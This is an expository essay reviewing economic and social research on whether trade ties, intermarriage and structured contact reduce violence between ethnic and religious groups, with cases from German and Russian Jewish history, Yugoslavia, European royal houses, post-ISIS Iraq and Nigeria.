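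**A way to share the gains.** Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa had networks that were hard to copy, but these depended on family and community ties. Few outsiders could join, so a small minority kept much of the profit and became a tempting target. Paying rulers for protection can make matters worse, because a ruler may allow occasional attacks to remind the minority why it needs to pay. The Ismailis of East Africa, followers of the Aga Khan, have been safer. They have built schools and hospitals open to everyone, and their organizations often commit to avoiding corrupt deals with politicians.

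A shipper with contacts in Hormuz and Cairo could withhold his services or move to another port, and the landowner knew it. If a shipper had no alternative, the landowner could rob him, keep using his services, and perhaps rob him again.

None of these calculations includes any concern for the shipper. If the landowner cared enough about the shipper's welfare, he would leave him alone in every row of the table.

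### Lenders, grain traders and pogroms

In Protestant parts of Germany, the Christian majority learned to do the moneylending that the Jewish minority had done for it. The medieval Catholic Church forbade Christians to charge interest but tolerated Jewish lending. Jews were also more likely to be literate, and moneylending became their main occupation in Germany. The Catholic ban remained after the Reformation began in 1517, but Protestant authorities allowed or at least tolerated lending by Christians, so Jews in Protestant areas now had competitors.

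In *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, Becker and Pascali (2018) compared 1,298 German cities in the two centuries before the Reformation and the two after it. They counted a city as persecuting Jews in a century if it killed or expelled any, which 13% of cities did in an average century. After the Reformation, persecution became 5.2 percentage points more common in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, largely because of cities where Jews had worked as moneylenders before the Reformation.

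Martin Luther's hatred of Jews is an obvious alternative explanation, since he wanted rulers to burn synagogues and expel Jews. But he wanted all Jews expelled, whatever their work, so his hatred does not easily explain why the change was concentrated in lending cities. Becker and Pascali acknowledge that some of Luther's readers may have directed their anger mainly at lenders. If competition was the main cause, the result supports the theory used to explain the Indian ports. It also suggests that two centuries of lending had created little goodwill to protect Jews once Christians could replace them.

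The Russian Empire is a harder case for the theory, because violence broke out there without any increase in competition. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, studied pogroms (mob attacks on Jews) between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which the law confined most of the empire's Jews. Jews made up 11% of the Pale's population but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders. They lent to peasants and sold grain to townspeople, and few of them farmed, so their work complemented the majority's.

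Most pogroms in the Russian Empire came in three waves, each when crop failures coincided with political turmoil, such as the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881. Hunger alone did not cause them, since no wave followed the famine of 1891, the empire's largest, which came in a politically stable period.

Grosfeld and colleagues divided the Pale into 576 squares. In an average year, a square had a 0.5% chance of a pogrom. When turmoil coincided with a local crop failure and high grain prices, the chance was close to zero where there were no Jewish lenders and few Jewish grain traders. It was 12.5% where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish.

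They explain this by lenders' expectations of future business. In a bad year, a lender would normally postpone or cancel a peasant's debt to keep the peasant's business. Political turmoil made future business uncertain. After the tsar's murder, for example, peasants feared that his successor would bring back serfdom. A lender who doubted that he would see a peasant again had to demand his money at once, just when the peasant could not pay, and some debtors turned to violence.

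Pogroms were no more common where Jews dominated trade in other goods, although those traders were just as visible. This counts against the simpler explanation that people blamed Jews for all their misfortunes. If turmoil had merely weakened the police, ordinary crime would have risen in the same way before 1917, but it did not. Jews may still have become lenders more often in places that were already hostile to them. Grosfeld and colleagues found no sign of this in the locations of earlier anti-Jewish violence or of publishers of antisemitic books, though both are rough measures of hostility.

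The pogroms are consistent with Jha's account, since Jews in the Pale could not easily move elsewhere and so lacked one of the protections that Muslim shippers had. They also show that complementary work can fail to protect a minority when people stop expecting a shared future, as in the last row of the payoff table. The type of service probably matters too, because a cloth seller loses a customer if his shipper disappears, while a peasant who cannot pay his debts may hope that his lender and the loan records disappear.

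Lending does not always lead to violence in a crisis. During the Black Death, mobs across western Europe attacked Jews, but research cited by Grosfeld and colleagues found that towns where Jews provided loans and trading services escaped the attacks.

### Changed minds or changed incentives

A low number of riots shows restraint, but it is much weaker evidence that Hindus in the ports liked or cared about Muslims. One Bohra in Surat told Jha in 2007 that the residents of an apartment complex had refused to rent to him when he said he was Muslim, but welcomed him when he added that he was a Bohra. Centuries of trade had apparently given the Bohras a good name, but the residents treated them as an exception and remained prejudiced against other Muslims.

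In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) tested more directly whether markets change minds. Before Israel's election of March 2015, they randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish voters to a control group or to receive financial assets worth about $50 or $100. Some assets tracked Israeli companies or share indexes, and others tracked Palestinian ones. Those with assets could trade part of their holdings each week for up to seven weeks. Participants answered questions about politics in separate surveys, which they did not connect with the investments, so they had no reason to give the answers the researchers might want.

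Investing moved votes toward parties that favoured peace talks. In the control group, 25% voted for these parties and 36% for parties sceptical of negotiations. Among investors, the vote for parties favouring talks was 4 to 6 percentage points higher, and the vote for sceptical parties was 4 to 5 points lower. The two groups' voting intentions still differed a year later.

The effect was at least as strong among investors whose assets the researchers had sold before election day, so a wish to raise share values does not fully explain how people voted. Participants seem to have changed their minds about the costs of conflict. They became more willing to accept specific concessions and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy.

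This change of attitude is mainly toward a policy and its benefits for their own country. A voter can decide that war is bad for Israeli business without feeling any more for Palestinians. If a stake in the other side's success were what mattered, owning Palestinian assets might have had a larger effect than owning Israeli ones, but it did not clearly do so. That comparison is uncertain, because Israeli shares performed better during the experiment and people with Palestinian assets took less interest in their holdings.

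Jha, Shayo and Weiss later found that exposure to financial markets also increases trust in people generally, especially among the politically polarized. Greater trust could make it easier to deal with outsiders, but people can trust someone to behave well without caring about his welfare.

### Markets and fairness toward strangers

Research across many societies also supports the idea that markets can change how people treat strangers. In 2010, Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in 15 societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to wage earners in the United States. In one game, a player chose how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous person, who could not reward or punish the player. People in communities that bought more of their food, rather than producing it, tended to give more. So did followers of world religions such as Islam and Christianity.

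Giving money to someone who can't return the favour shows a willingness to sacrifice for others more clearly than refraining from a riot does. Henrich and colleagues suggest that as societies came to rely on exchange with strangers, they developed norms of fairness that people follow even when nobody can enforce them. If so, trade might gradually make people generous even when they gain nothing from it. But recipients in the game generally came from the giver's own society, so it did not test generosity toward a rival religious or ethnic group. The causation may also run the other way, if fairer societies find it easier to develop markets.

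The economist Benjamin Enke addressed that second problem in *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), using the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Those that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about helping, trust and moral rules that apply to everyone. The pattern held when he compared neighbouring societies and when he used closeness to old trade routes to predict which societies had markets, which makes it more likely that trade was part of the cause. But folk tales record what people praise, and a community can admire kindness to strangers in its stories while treating a particular group of strangers badly.

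## Intermarriage in Yugoslavia and among Europe's ruling families

Marriage between groups should give people a more lasting interest in the other side's safety than trade does, because a trading partner can be replaced but a daughter who has married abroad, or the grandchildren she raises there, cannot. Testing this is difficult because people seldom marry into a group they hate. In Yugoslavia, people of different nationalities married each other for decades before war broke out between those nationalities. Europe's royal families allow a better test, because deaths from illness and old age ended ties between them whether or not the families were on good terms.

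### Cause or symptom

Mixed marriages and peace could occur together for two reasons. The marriages may help prevent violence, because the couple's relatives now have someone to lose on the other side and hear about that side's troubles at family meals. Or they may only be a sign that the groups already got on, since couples are more likely to meet, fall in love and expect their families to tolerate the match where prejudice is weak. In either case, places with many mixed marriages will tend to be peaceful, so comparing places can't show whether the marriages helped.

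There is good evidence that intermarriage is partly a result of earlier contact between groups. Kalmbach, Sarvimäki and Wren-Lewis (2022), in *The Impact of Childhood Immigrant Exposure on Adult Intermarriage*, used records of where everyone in Finland born between 1977 and 1999 grew up. They compared children from the same neighbourhoods who were born in different years and so happened to have more or fewer immigrants living nearby. Native Finns with more immigrant neighbours in childhood were more likely to marry an immigrant as adults, and changed attitudes or preferences probably account for part of the effect.

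Sociologists use intermarriage rates both to count family ties between groups and to judge how the groups feel about each other. The raw percentage of mixed marriages is enough for counting ties, because a marriage connects two families even if the spouses had few other candidates. To judge feelings, sociologists have to correct for group size, because a member of a tiny group meets mostly outsiders and may marry one without being especially tolerant.

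### Mixed marriages before the war

Botev (1994), in *Where East Meets West*, found from Yugoslavia's marriage registers that about 12 to 13% of new marriages between 1962 and 1989 were mixed, with no clear upward trend. In the United States in 1980, about 30% of marriages among white Americans were between people of different ancestries. Yugoslavia's communist leaders nevertheless maintained that its peoples were growing together, and in 1991 American newspapers wrote of thousands of mixed families caught up in the conflict.

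The last column below uses the 1981 census to show how often two residents picked at random would have belonged to different groups.

| Republic or province | Mixed marriages, 1962–64 | Mixed marriages, 1987–89 | If people had paired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vojvodina (northern Serbia) | 22.5% | 28.4% | 65% |
| Croatia | 15.8% | 17.4% | 41% |
| Montenegro | 17.9% | 13.1% | 50% |
| Slovenia | 7.7% | 13.0% | 18% |
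| Bosnia-Herzegovina | 11.4% | 11.9% | 70% |
| Serbia without its two provinces | 8.5% | 10.4% | 27% |
| Macedonia | 13.5% | 7.8% | 51% |
| Kosovo (southern Serbia) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 38% |

Bosnia's intermarriage rate was close to the Yugoslav average, but its population was so varied that random pairing would have produced about six times as many mixed marriages. Part of the gap was due to geography, since a Croat in a Croat village had few Serbs or Muslims nearby to marry.

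Botev used statistical models to separate people's preference for marrying within their own group from the effect of group sizes. A score of 1 means members of a group married each other as often as chance would produce, and the scores work roughly like odds. In Bosnia, the score was about 7 for Muslims (now usually called Bosniaks), 8 for Serbs and 17 for Croats. Albanians in Serbia outside its two provinces scored 269. Serbs were the group most open to intermarriage in Yugoslavia as a whole, but they were less open in Bosnia and Croatia than anywhere else.

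These figures depend on what people told the registrar. Botev mentions five brothers in Macedonia, of whom two called themselves Macedonian, two Bulgarian, and one sometimes Serbian and sometimes Yugoslav. If all five married Macedonian women from the same background, the register would show three mixed marriages. Botev thinks such cases were too rare to affect the figures much.

Vojvodina had the most mixed marriages and, when Botev wrote, little ethnic conflict. He attributes the high rate mainly to the province's many small ethnic groups, whose members had few potential partners within their own group. Bosnia's three main groups were each large enough for most people to marry within them. If he is right, Vojvodina's marriages came partly from a shortage of alternatives, so they are weak evidence of tolerance but a rather good test of whether intermarriage keeps the peace. Botev suggests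 that the marriages may have helped, but Vojvodina is only one province and differed from Bosnia in many other ways.

### Family ties and the wars of the 1990s

If marriage ties prevent violence, the groups with the fewest ties to Serbs should have been the most likely to fight them. Data from the 1981 census broadly fit this prediction. About one in seven married Montenegrins had a Serbian spouse, compared with one in 13 Hungarians, one in 25 Croats, one in 90 Muslims and one in 250 Albanians. Montenegro stayed in a federation with Serbia, while Muslims and Albanians fought Serbian forces.

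Adjusted for group size, Croats were about as willing as Montenegrins to marry Serbs, or only slightly less so, and more willing than any of the other groups. Yet Serbs and Croats fought a brutal war. One could argue that willingness doesn't matter if it leads to few marriages, and only one Croat in 25 married a Serb. But in that case, the low rates in Yugoslavia show only that a few marriages did not prevent war, not whether many would have.

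Comparisons with other countries don't settle how much intermarriage would be enough to prevent violence. In Turkey, there was violence between Turks and Kurds despite an intermarriage rate of about 8%. In Latvia, about 16% of marriages joined Latvians and Russians, and there was no open violence after the country left the Soviet Union. These are too few countries to infer a threshold from, and their governments and armies were also very different.

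In *Reaction to the Special Issue of AEER*, Gagnon objects that national averages are the wrong evidence, because the question is how people lived where the fighting happened. In Croatia during the 1980s, about 30% of Serbs who married took a Croat spouse. This is compatible with the low rate among Croats because Croats outnumbered Serbs there by more than six to one, so the same marriages involved only about 5% of the Croats who married. In the Sarajevo region, a quarter of marriages were mixed.

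Gagnon estimates that almost half of the Serbs who married in the mixed parts of Slavonia, where he says the war in Croatia was worst, married Croats. He assumes that Serbs in majority-Serb areas, about 30% of Croatia's Serbs, seldom married non-Serbs. Even if none of them did, the figure for all other Serbs in Croatia, in the cities as well as Slavonia, would be 43%. His estimate is therefore somewhat high, but he is right that some of the worst violence took place where Serbs and Croats had married each other in large numbers.

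He concludes that outsiders brought the violence into tolerant towns. If so, Botev is wrong to treat the country's collapse as unsurprising, but intermarriage was also a poor defence against violence. It may have made neighbours friendlier without giving them any power over the politicians and armed men who started the war. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, critics accuse the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević of stirring up ethnic animosity to stay in power.

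A large part of the population had a personal reason to want peace. About 800,000 couples entered mixed marriages between 1945 and 1991, according to the news agency IPS, and a former head of the statistics office said it was hard to find anyone without a relative in a mixed marriage. That claim is plausible even at Botev's low rates. If 12% of marriages were mixed and evenly spread, someone with 20 married couples in the extended family would have a 92% chance of having at least one mixed couple among them. But mixed couples were concentrated in certain places, so the true chance was lower.

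In August 1991, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* warned in a headline that the war could put Serb and Croat spouses in opposing armed camps. The sociologist Rogers Brubaker distinguishes marriages that are mixed only in name from those in which the difference matters to the spouses. War can turn the first kind into the second without either spouse changing their mind about the other. The war also made new mixed marriages harder. A lecturer in Sarajevo told RFE/RL that the movement of people had separated Bosnia's groups, so mixed marriages are now found mostly in the more urban areas that are still diverse.

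### When a royal relative died

Most Yugoslavs with relatives on the other side had no say in whether to fight, but Europe's monarchs often did. *A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) combines royal family trees with records of wars between 1495 and 1918, covering 865 pairs of Christian monarchies. The average pair was at war in 4% of years, while Austria and France were at war in 25%.

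The researchers measured how closely two rulers were connected by counting the links between them through living parents, children, siblings and spouses. If one king's daughter was married to another king's son, the kings were three links apart (father to daughter, wife to husband, son to father). The researchers then divided 1 by the number of links, so closer ties scored higher, and they gave unconnected rulers a score of zero.

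A simple comparison shows no consistent relation between royal marriages and war. But rulers arranged marriages partly to end or prevent wars, which could hide a real benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival kingdoms have a 10% chance of war each year and a marriage cuts it to 6%, while two friendly kingdoms have a 4% chance and don't arrange a marriage. The related rulers will be more likely to fight, even though the marriage helped. In Yugoslavia, a simple comparison would probably overstate the benefit of intermarriage, because tolerant people were more likely to marry outside their group and less likely to want a war.

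The Dutch scholar Erasmus suggested a way around the problem in 1516, when he complained that a marriage cannot secure lasting peace because the bond breaks when one spouse dies. According to AEA's *Family ties* (2021), this gave Benzell the idea of studying deaths instead of weddings. Kings have no control over when a daughter-in-law dies of a fever, whereas they choose when their children marry.

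Benzell and Cooke found 274 people who died while on the shortest family path between two rulers. On average, each was on the path between 16 pairs of rulers. The researchers left out 12 deaths with possible political causes: seven assassinations, four executions and the death of a duke hit by a cannonball. Most of the others whose cause of death they could identify died of old age, illness or childbirth.

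After such a death the two rulers were less closely connected for about a decade, and wars between them were more common for about eight years. The size of the effect comes from multiplying two estimates:

1. A typical death lowered the closeness score by 0.06, roughly the difference between four links (1/4) and five (1/5).
2. The chance of war in a given year rose by 0.275 for each full point of closeness lost.
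3. A typical death therefore raised the chance of war by 0.06 × 0.275, or about 1.65 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.8 points.

That is an increase of about two fifths over the average of 4%. New wars became more likely and existing ones lasted longer. If two kings were connected only by a pair of married children, losing that connection would lower the score by 1/3 and raise the yearly chance of war by 9.2 percentage points. The AEA reports that the figure in the final version of the research is 9.5 points. These larger figures are extrapolations, because most deaths only lengthened the path between rulers.

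Benzell and Cooke found no increase in war when they counted all deaths of rulers' close relatives, not only deaths of relatives who connected two rulers. This is evidence against the idea that royal deaths caused war by upsetting a king or disrupting his court. The researchers also generated 10,000 random sets of imaginary deaths, and none produced an effect as large as the one they found for real deaths of relatives who connected two rulers.

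Living family ties still seem to have made war less likely, but perhaps by less than the estimate of 0.275 implies. Wars were already somewhat more frequent just before the deaths that broke ties, perhaps because dying relatives could no longer mediate, or because historians date some wars from earlier skirmishes. When the researchers left out the deaths of reigning monarchs, the estimate fell to 0.150. Part of the main effect may therefore come from empty thrones and inexperienced successors, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

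Common ancestry did not have the same benefit. Rulers who shared a grandparent were, if anything, about 2.3 percentage points more likely to fight in a given year, though this result is not statistically significant. Cousins can have rival claims to a throne, which was Erasmus's main objection to royal marriages.

### Peace between cousins, and their subjects

In the 1580s, 11% of pairs of monarchs had a living family connection, but by the 1910s more than 95% did. Benzell and Cooke estimate that the growth of these ties explains 48% of the fall in war between monarchies after 1800. The estimate is rough because many other things changed over those centuries, and the First World War broke out when the family network was at its densest. George V of Britain and Wilhelm II of Germany were grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Nicholas II of Russia had married her granddaughter. Wilhelm and Nicholas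 exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky" as war approached. Wilhelm said of Victoria, who had died in 1901, "If my grandmother had been alive, she would never have allowed it," as he signed the order to mobilize.

Fewer wars between related rulers do not show that those rulers cared about each other's subjects. A princess at a foreign court could pass messages that helped settle a dispute, but she could also be a hostage or a spy. The Habsburg ruler Ferdinand I received regular reports from his daughter Catherine on her husband, the king of Poland, and his dealings with Muscovy. A king might also avoid damaging a neighbouring country because he hoped his grandson would inherit it. AEA acknowledges that concern for relatives may not have been the main reason for peace. Even if it was, a king who avoided war for his daughter's sake could still be indifferent to the peasants his army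 would have killed.

Family loyalty could also spread a war. When Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against the Habsburgs and chose Frederick V of the Palatinate as king in 1619, his father-in-law ruled England, his wife's uncle ruled Denmark and his brother-in-law ruled Brandenburg. All three states eventually entered the Thirty Years' War. Philip III of Spain, somewhat reluctantly, backed his Austrian cousins. Marriages between Catholic and Protestant royal houses had become very rare, so family ties strengthened each religious camp but rarely connected the two. A king who helps his relatives against everyone else behaves much like the people in Bruneau's experiments who empathized mainly with their own side.

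### Whether in-laws change their minds

A marriage can widen concern among ordinary people only if the family's feeling for one son-in-law spreads to the rest of his group. Relatives can come to accept the individual. SciPod's *The Myth of the Post-Racial Family* describes interviews by the sociologist Chandra Waring with members of multiracial American families. One man, Isaac, recalled that in the 1990s his girlfriend's white father would not let him into the driveway when he came to pick her up. Years later, after Isaac had married her, her father greeted him with hugs.

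That story doesn't show how the father-in-law treats other men who look like Isaac. Rice University's *Interracial relationships don’t always make people less racist* summarizes a 2023 review by Bratter and Campbell, who argue that an interracial marriage is no sign of openness in the extended family. White people with a Black best friend sometimes describe him as an exception, as residents in Surat did with their Bohra neighbour. Some families also stay close by never discussing race, so the white relatives may learn little about what their in-laws put up with.

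Others learn a good deal. A note in Waring's *My Dad Is Racist as Hell* mentions a woman who deliberately met a landlord without her Black partner or her biracial sons, evidently because she expected their presence to count against her. For someone in her position, discrimination against Black people is a practical problem for her household, which gives her a reason to oppose it that a friendly colleague may lack. A grandparent or an uncle who visits twice a year might never notice the discrimination.

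Self-selection also affects relatives. In a Dutch survey of 6,632 native adults, people from tightly knit families with strong norms and frequent contact were less willing to accept an in-law from an ethnic minority, while people from affectionate families were more willing. If the strictest families discourage such marriages, the relatives whose attitudes could improve most will be the least likely to gain an in-law from another group.

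Psychologists use the term "extended contact" for knowing that a member of one's own group has a close relationship with an outsider. It can improve attitudes by suggesting that one's own group approves of such relationships. A marriage may not suggest this, however. Paterson, Turner and Conner found in *Extended contact through cross-group romantic relationships* (2015) that couples from different groups encounter more disapproval than other couples. A teenager whose cousin marries an outsider sees the couple's happiness, but he may also see his aunts refuse to attend the wedding, so he may get conflicting lessons about whether outsiders belong in the family.

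*Influence of Direct and Extended Contact on the Development of Acculturation Preferences* (2017), a longitudinal study, found that indirect contact changed what members of a majority group believed their own group approved of. This supports the idea that people take cues from others' relationships, but the study concerned indirect contact in general, and a relative's disapproval of a marriage is a different kind of cue from a friend's friendship. To test the effect of marriage directly, researchers would need to question parents, siblings and cousins before the couple met and again some years after the wedding. They would also need to ask about strangers from the spouse's group, since a man can be affectionate toward his Black son-in-law and still keep other Black men off his property.

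## Contact after violence in Iraq and Nigeria

*Overcoming the Trust Deficit* (Mousa, 2018) reports that fewer than 3% of the 515 studies in Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 meta-analysis involved groups in conflict. Three field experiments have since tested contact where violence was recent or ongoing. In northern Iraq, Christians whom the Islamic State (ISIS) had driven from their homes played football with Muslims. In Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots, Christians and Muslims took a computer course together. In central Nigeria, farmers and herders ran joint building projects while their communities were fighting over land. The footballers and the students behaved better than comparable men towards people they knew from the other group, but their opinion of that group as a whole hardly changed. Only the farmers and herders ended up with better opinions of each other than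 people had in similar places without a programme.

### Muslim teammates in northern Iraq

In June 2014 ISIS captured Mosul, and about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes two-month leagues that Mousa organized for amateur teams of displaced Christians. Each team agreed to take three extra players. She paired teams whose members felt they had similar amounts in common with Sunni Arabs, then randomly chose which team in each pair would receive Muslims and which would receive more Christians.

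ISIS had displaced all the Muslim players too, and just over half of them were Shia, a branch of Islam that ISIS also persecuted. Choosing displaced players ensured that no Christian would have to play beside a possible ISIS collaborator. The table compares Christians on mixed teams with those on all-Christian teams.

| Outcome | Muslims concerned | Time after the season | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
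| Would join a mixed team next season | Future teammates | 2 weeks to 5 months | +13 points |
| Voted for a Muslim to win a sportsmanship prize | Players on other teams | 2 weeks to 5 months | +26 points |
| Trained with Muslims at least once a week | Teammates and other players | 6 months | +49 points |
| Came to a mixed dinner with dancing | Players, their families and friends | 3 weeks to 5 months | None detectable |
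| Used an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul | Strangers | 1 to 4 months | None detectable |
| Gave $1 to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | Strangers | 2 weeks to 5 months | None detectable |

Players could not vote for their own teammates, so their votes for the prize show that goodwill had spread to Muslims elsewhere in the league. The training result is the largest effect and the best evidence of a lasting change, but part of it follows from the design, because a man whose team already includes three Muslims will keep training with Muslims unless they leave or the team breaks up. Mousa points out that 15% of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood. That is only a few teams in a study of 42, but teams that kept their Muslim players for six months also did so by choice, since nobody required it.

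Christians with Muslim teammates were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and no less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered. However, they agreed more strongly that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary.

The exception was players on mixed teams that reached the final, who also behaved better toward Muslim strangers. Mousa had not registered this analysis in advance, and few teams reach a final, so it is only a hint that contact may need to go exceptionally well to affect how people treat strangers.

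Earlier drafts are a reason for caution about the exact numbers. The 2018 draft covered only 14 teams and reported that players with Muslim teammates were 26 points more likely to attend a mixed social event, which the full study did not confirm. *Creating Coexistence* (Mousa 2019) reported differences of 12, 16 and 34 points for the outcomes that she later put at 13, 26 and 49. Both versions show the improvement toward fellow players, but its size evidently depends on the data and the analysis. Her data and code have been public since August 2020, as *Replication files for "Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer"*, and there seems to be no published correction or independent re-analysis.

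### A computer course in Kaduna

In February 2000 a dispute over Islamic law led to four days of rioting in Kaduna. A government inquiry counted 1,295 deaths, and other sources suggest there were far more. The city's north is now mainly Muslim and its south mainly Christian, with a river between them.

For *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Scacco and Warren (2018) surveyed 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor neighbourhoods that had seen violence. They randomly chose 549 for a free computer course and only surveyed the other 300. They assigned about a third of the students to classes of their own religion and the rest to mixed classes. For 16 weeks the students worked in pairs, each pair sharing a laptop, with no mention of prejudice or peace in the lessons.

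The students liked the course, and 92% had been in touch with their partner since it ended. But when interviewers visited four to six weeks later, men from mixed classes were no less prejudiced than men from single-religion classes and felt no more empathy for people of the other religion. The sample was large enough to detect an effect as big as the 0.43 SD in the 2006 meta-analysis, but the study could easily have missed one of 0.1 SD.

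The men also played a game in which each divided ten notes, worth 100 naira in total (about 50 US cents), between himself and another participant. He knew the other man's first name, which in Kaduna reveals a person's religion. Scacco and Warren measured discrimination as the gap between what men gave to members of their own religion and what they gave to members of the other.

| | Notes to own religion | Notes to other religion | Gap (before rounding) |
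|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed class | 2.99 | 2.83 | 0.17 |
| Single-religion class | 3.16 | 2.62 | 0.54 |
| No course | 2.57 | 2.38 | 0.19 |

Men from mixed classes discriminated about two thirds less than men from single-religion classes, but no less than men who took no course. Without this last group, the study would have appeared to show that contact reduced discrimination. Scacco and Warren suggest that men from single-religion classes discriminated more because 16 weeks of making friends within their own religion made them more loyal to it. On this reading, mixing prevented the course from increasing discrimination, but did not reduce the discrimination that already existed.

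The amount outsiders received is a better measure of whether concern for them grew than the size of the gap. It was highest after mixed classes, at 2.83 notes compared with 2.38 without the course. Men from single-religion classes discriminated most, but they also gave more to the other religion than men who took no course, because they had become more generous to everyone, especially their own side. Just over half of the increase seen after mixed classes also occurred in single-religion classes, so contact with outsiders can't explain that part. Scacco and Warren think students became more generous because they felt fortunate to have won a place. The remaining fifth of a note could be due to contact or to chance.

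Some of the recipients were classmates, so the researchers also looked only at gifts to strangers. Mixed classes still had a smaller gap than single-religion classes, but the difference was no longer statistically significant overall, though it remained clear among Christians. In another game, a man could destroy other people's 50-naira notes and earn 10 naira for each one. Men from mixed classes discriminated slightly less when choosing whose notes to destroy, but not when the owners were strangers.

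### Farmers and herders

Conflict between farmers and herders in Nigeria's Middle Belt killed about 7,000 people between 2014 and 2019. A typical feud starts when cattle eat a farmer's crops. The farmer can't tell whose cattle they were, so he steals some from whichever herder he can, and the thefts and reprisals continue until someone is attacked. The two sides also have reasons to cooperate, since farmers have traditionally traded grain and the stubble in their fields for milk, meat and manure.

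*How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (Grady, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 15 sites, each with a farming community and a herding community whose clashes had caused deaths in the past year. The researchers randomly chose ten sites for a programme run by the aid organization Mercy Corps, which employed all four of them at the time. Committees with equal numbers of farmers and herders received grants of about $2,000 and then $25,000 to build things both sides could use, such as wells and market stalls. Mercy Corps also trained local leaders in mediation and held public meetings about the causes of the conflict.

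After 18 months the researchers surveyed randomly chosen residents, most of whom had not taken part in the programme. Trust in the other side had stayed level or risen slightly in the programme sites but had fallen sharply in the five other sites. Without those five sites for comparison, the programme would have appeared to do almost nothing. In Kaduna, by contrast, comparison with an untreated group made contact look less effective.

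Residents of the programme sites also felt safer working in their fields, grazing their animals and going out at night. Observers who did not know what the researchers expected to find counted more herders buying and selling in the farmers' markets. But residents gave no more when offered the chance to put up to 1,000 naira, about half a week's earnings, into a fund for both communities. Grady and colleagues doubt that the fund measured cooperation, because the communities that gave most were so divided that they could not agree on who should hold the money. Their objection is fair, but without the fund there is little evidence that people would make sacrifices for the other side. The best evidence comes from one site, where farmers defended herders against vigilantes when they could have helped drive the herders out and taken their land.

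The results are encouraging, but 15 sites is a small sample, and the researchers tested only for improvement, which makes an improvement more likely to count as statistically significant. The two communities at each site also live only a couple of miles apart, so residents may have been thinking of those neighbours when they answered questions about the other group, and it is easier to trust the next village than to trust herders everywhere. Residents' trust in people of other religions, who were not part of the programme, did not change.

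### Exceptions to the rule

Lowe found the same difference between the outgroup members people had met and the wider outgroup across registered experiments, so war alone can't explain it. One explanation is subtyping, the habit of treating likeable outsiders as exceptions. A Christian who learns good things about his Muslim teammate may then take them as further evidence that the man is unusual.

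The Iraqi leagues made it easy for Christians to see their Muslim teammates as exceptions. In her 2018 draft, Mousa reports that Muslim players earned good reputations, which led their teammates to distinguish them from ISIS. That helped those players, but it suggests that other Muslims remained under suspicion until they had earned good reputations too. The players were also fellow victims of ISIS, which set them apart from the Muslims whom Christians feared most. Christians would learn little from a season with them about people who had stayed in Mosul under ISIS rule.

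Some of the evidence does not fit subtyping, in which people treat the outsiders they meet as exceptions to their group. Christians on mixed teams voted for Muslims on other teams, so they would have had to treat every Muslim in the league as an exception. Prejudice also did not fall in Kaduna's mixed classes, although meeting several outsiders should make subtyping harder. If the exception can always be made larger, subtyping would fit almost any result.

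Lowe proposes a better test, which is to measure how contact affects the treatment of people increasingly distant from those met, and to find where the benefit disappears. He also suggests checking whether the benefit spreads further when the outsiders seem typical of their group, or when participants stay aware of their own group membership. If people treat the outsiders they meet as exceptions, both conditions should help the benefit spread. None of the three experiments varied either condition.

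### Reasonable fear

People who have survived a massacre may have good reason to trust a teammate and still avoid strangers. For example, a Christian might put the chance that an unknown Muslim in Mosul would harm him at 1 in 20, and believe this as firmly as if he had met 20 such men and one had attacked him. Three Muslim teammates then treat him well for a season. If he counts them as three more meetings, his estimate for strangers falls only from 5% to 4.3%, or 1 in 23.

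His estimate for each teammate should fall much further, because he has watched that man for two months. Suppose a dangerous man would have a 1 in 10 chance of behaving well all season, while a harmless man certainly would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a well-behaved teammate is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

He now has good reason to train with his teammates every week and to refuse a free meal in Mosul. He has drawn a sensible conclusion from three good experiences, though someone else could see his refusal as prejudice that survived contact. He should probably learn even less from those experiences than the calculation assumes, because the organizers deliberately chose Muslims who were unlikely to be dangerous.

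The results for farmers and herders give this explanation some support, since both groups felt safer and herders spent more time in the farmers' markets. It can't explain everything, though, because fear is a poor reason to give people less when giving is safe. The Iraqi players could have given their dollar to a cancer ward or an orphanage without meeting anyone, and men in Kaduna risked nothing by sharing money with a stranger. Mousa also notes that a trip to Mosul took time and fuel, whereas voting for a prize was free. That may have kept some players away from the restaurant, but the donation was a dollar whichever charity they chose.

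People may also fear their own side, which can treat friendship with the enemy as treason. Grady and colleagues suggest that their programme influenced residents who took no part because they could see the committees at work and conclude that cooperation had become acceptable. They contrast this with the Iraqi football leagues, where they think players probably had to keep their contact private. But Mousa describes hundreds of spectators at the matches, and local Christian leaders had endorsed the leagues. If public visibility explains the difference, it must matter what people see, and a well that both villages use may persuade them more than a mixed football team.

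### Too little time

Two months of football or 16 weeks of classes may be too short to change beliefs that people formed over years of violence. Kaduna students who attended at least once went to an average of 22 two-hour sessions. The farmers and herders had 18 months, and theirs is the only one of the three experiments in which attitudes toward the other group clearly benefited.

But most of the people in that survey had not served on the committees. Grady and colleagues interviewed 287 residents before and after the programme, and only committee members reported more contact with the other side than people in the untreated sites. Attitudes seemed to improve about equally among members and non-members, though neither change was statistically significant. If non-members' attitudes did improve, more contact with the other side can't be the reason. They may have needed the 18 months to watch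 a well being built and see whether the committee would last.

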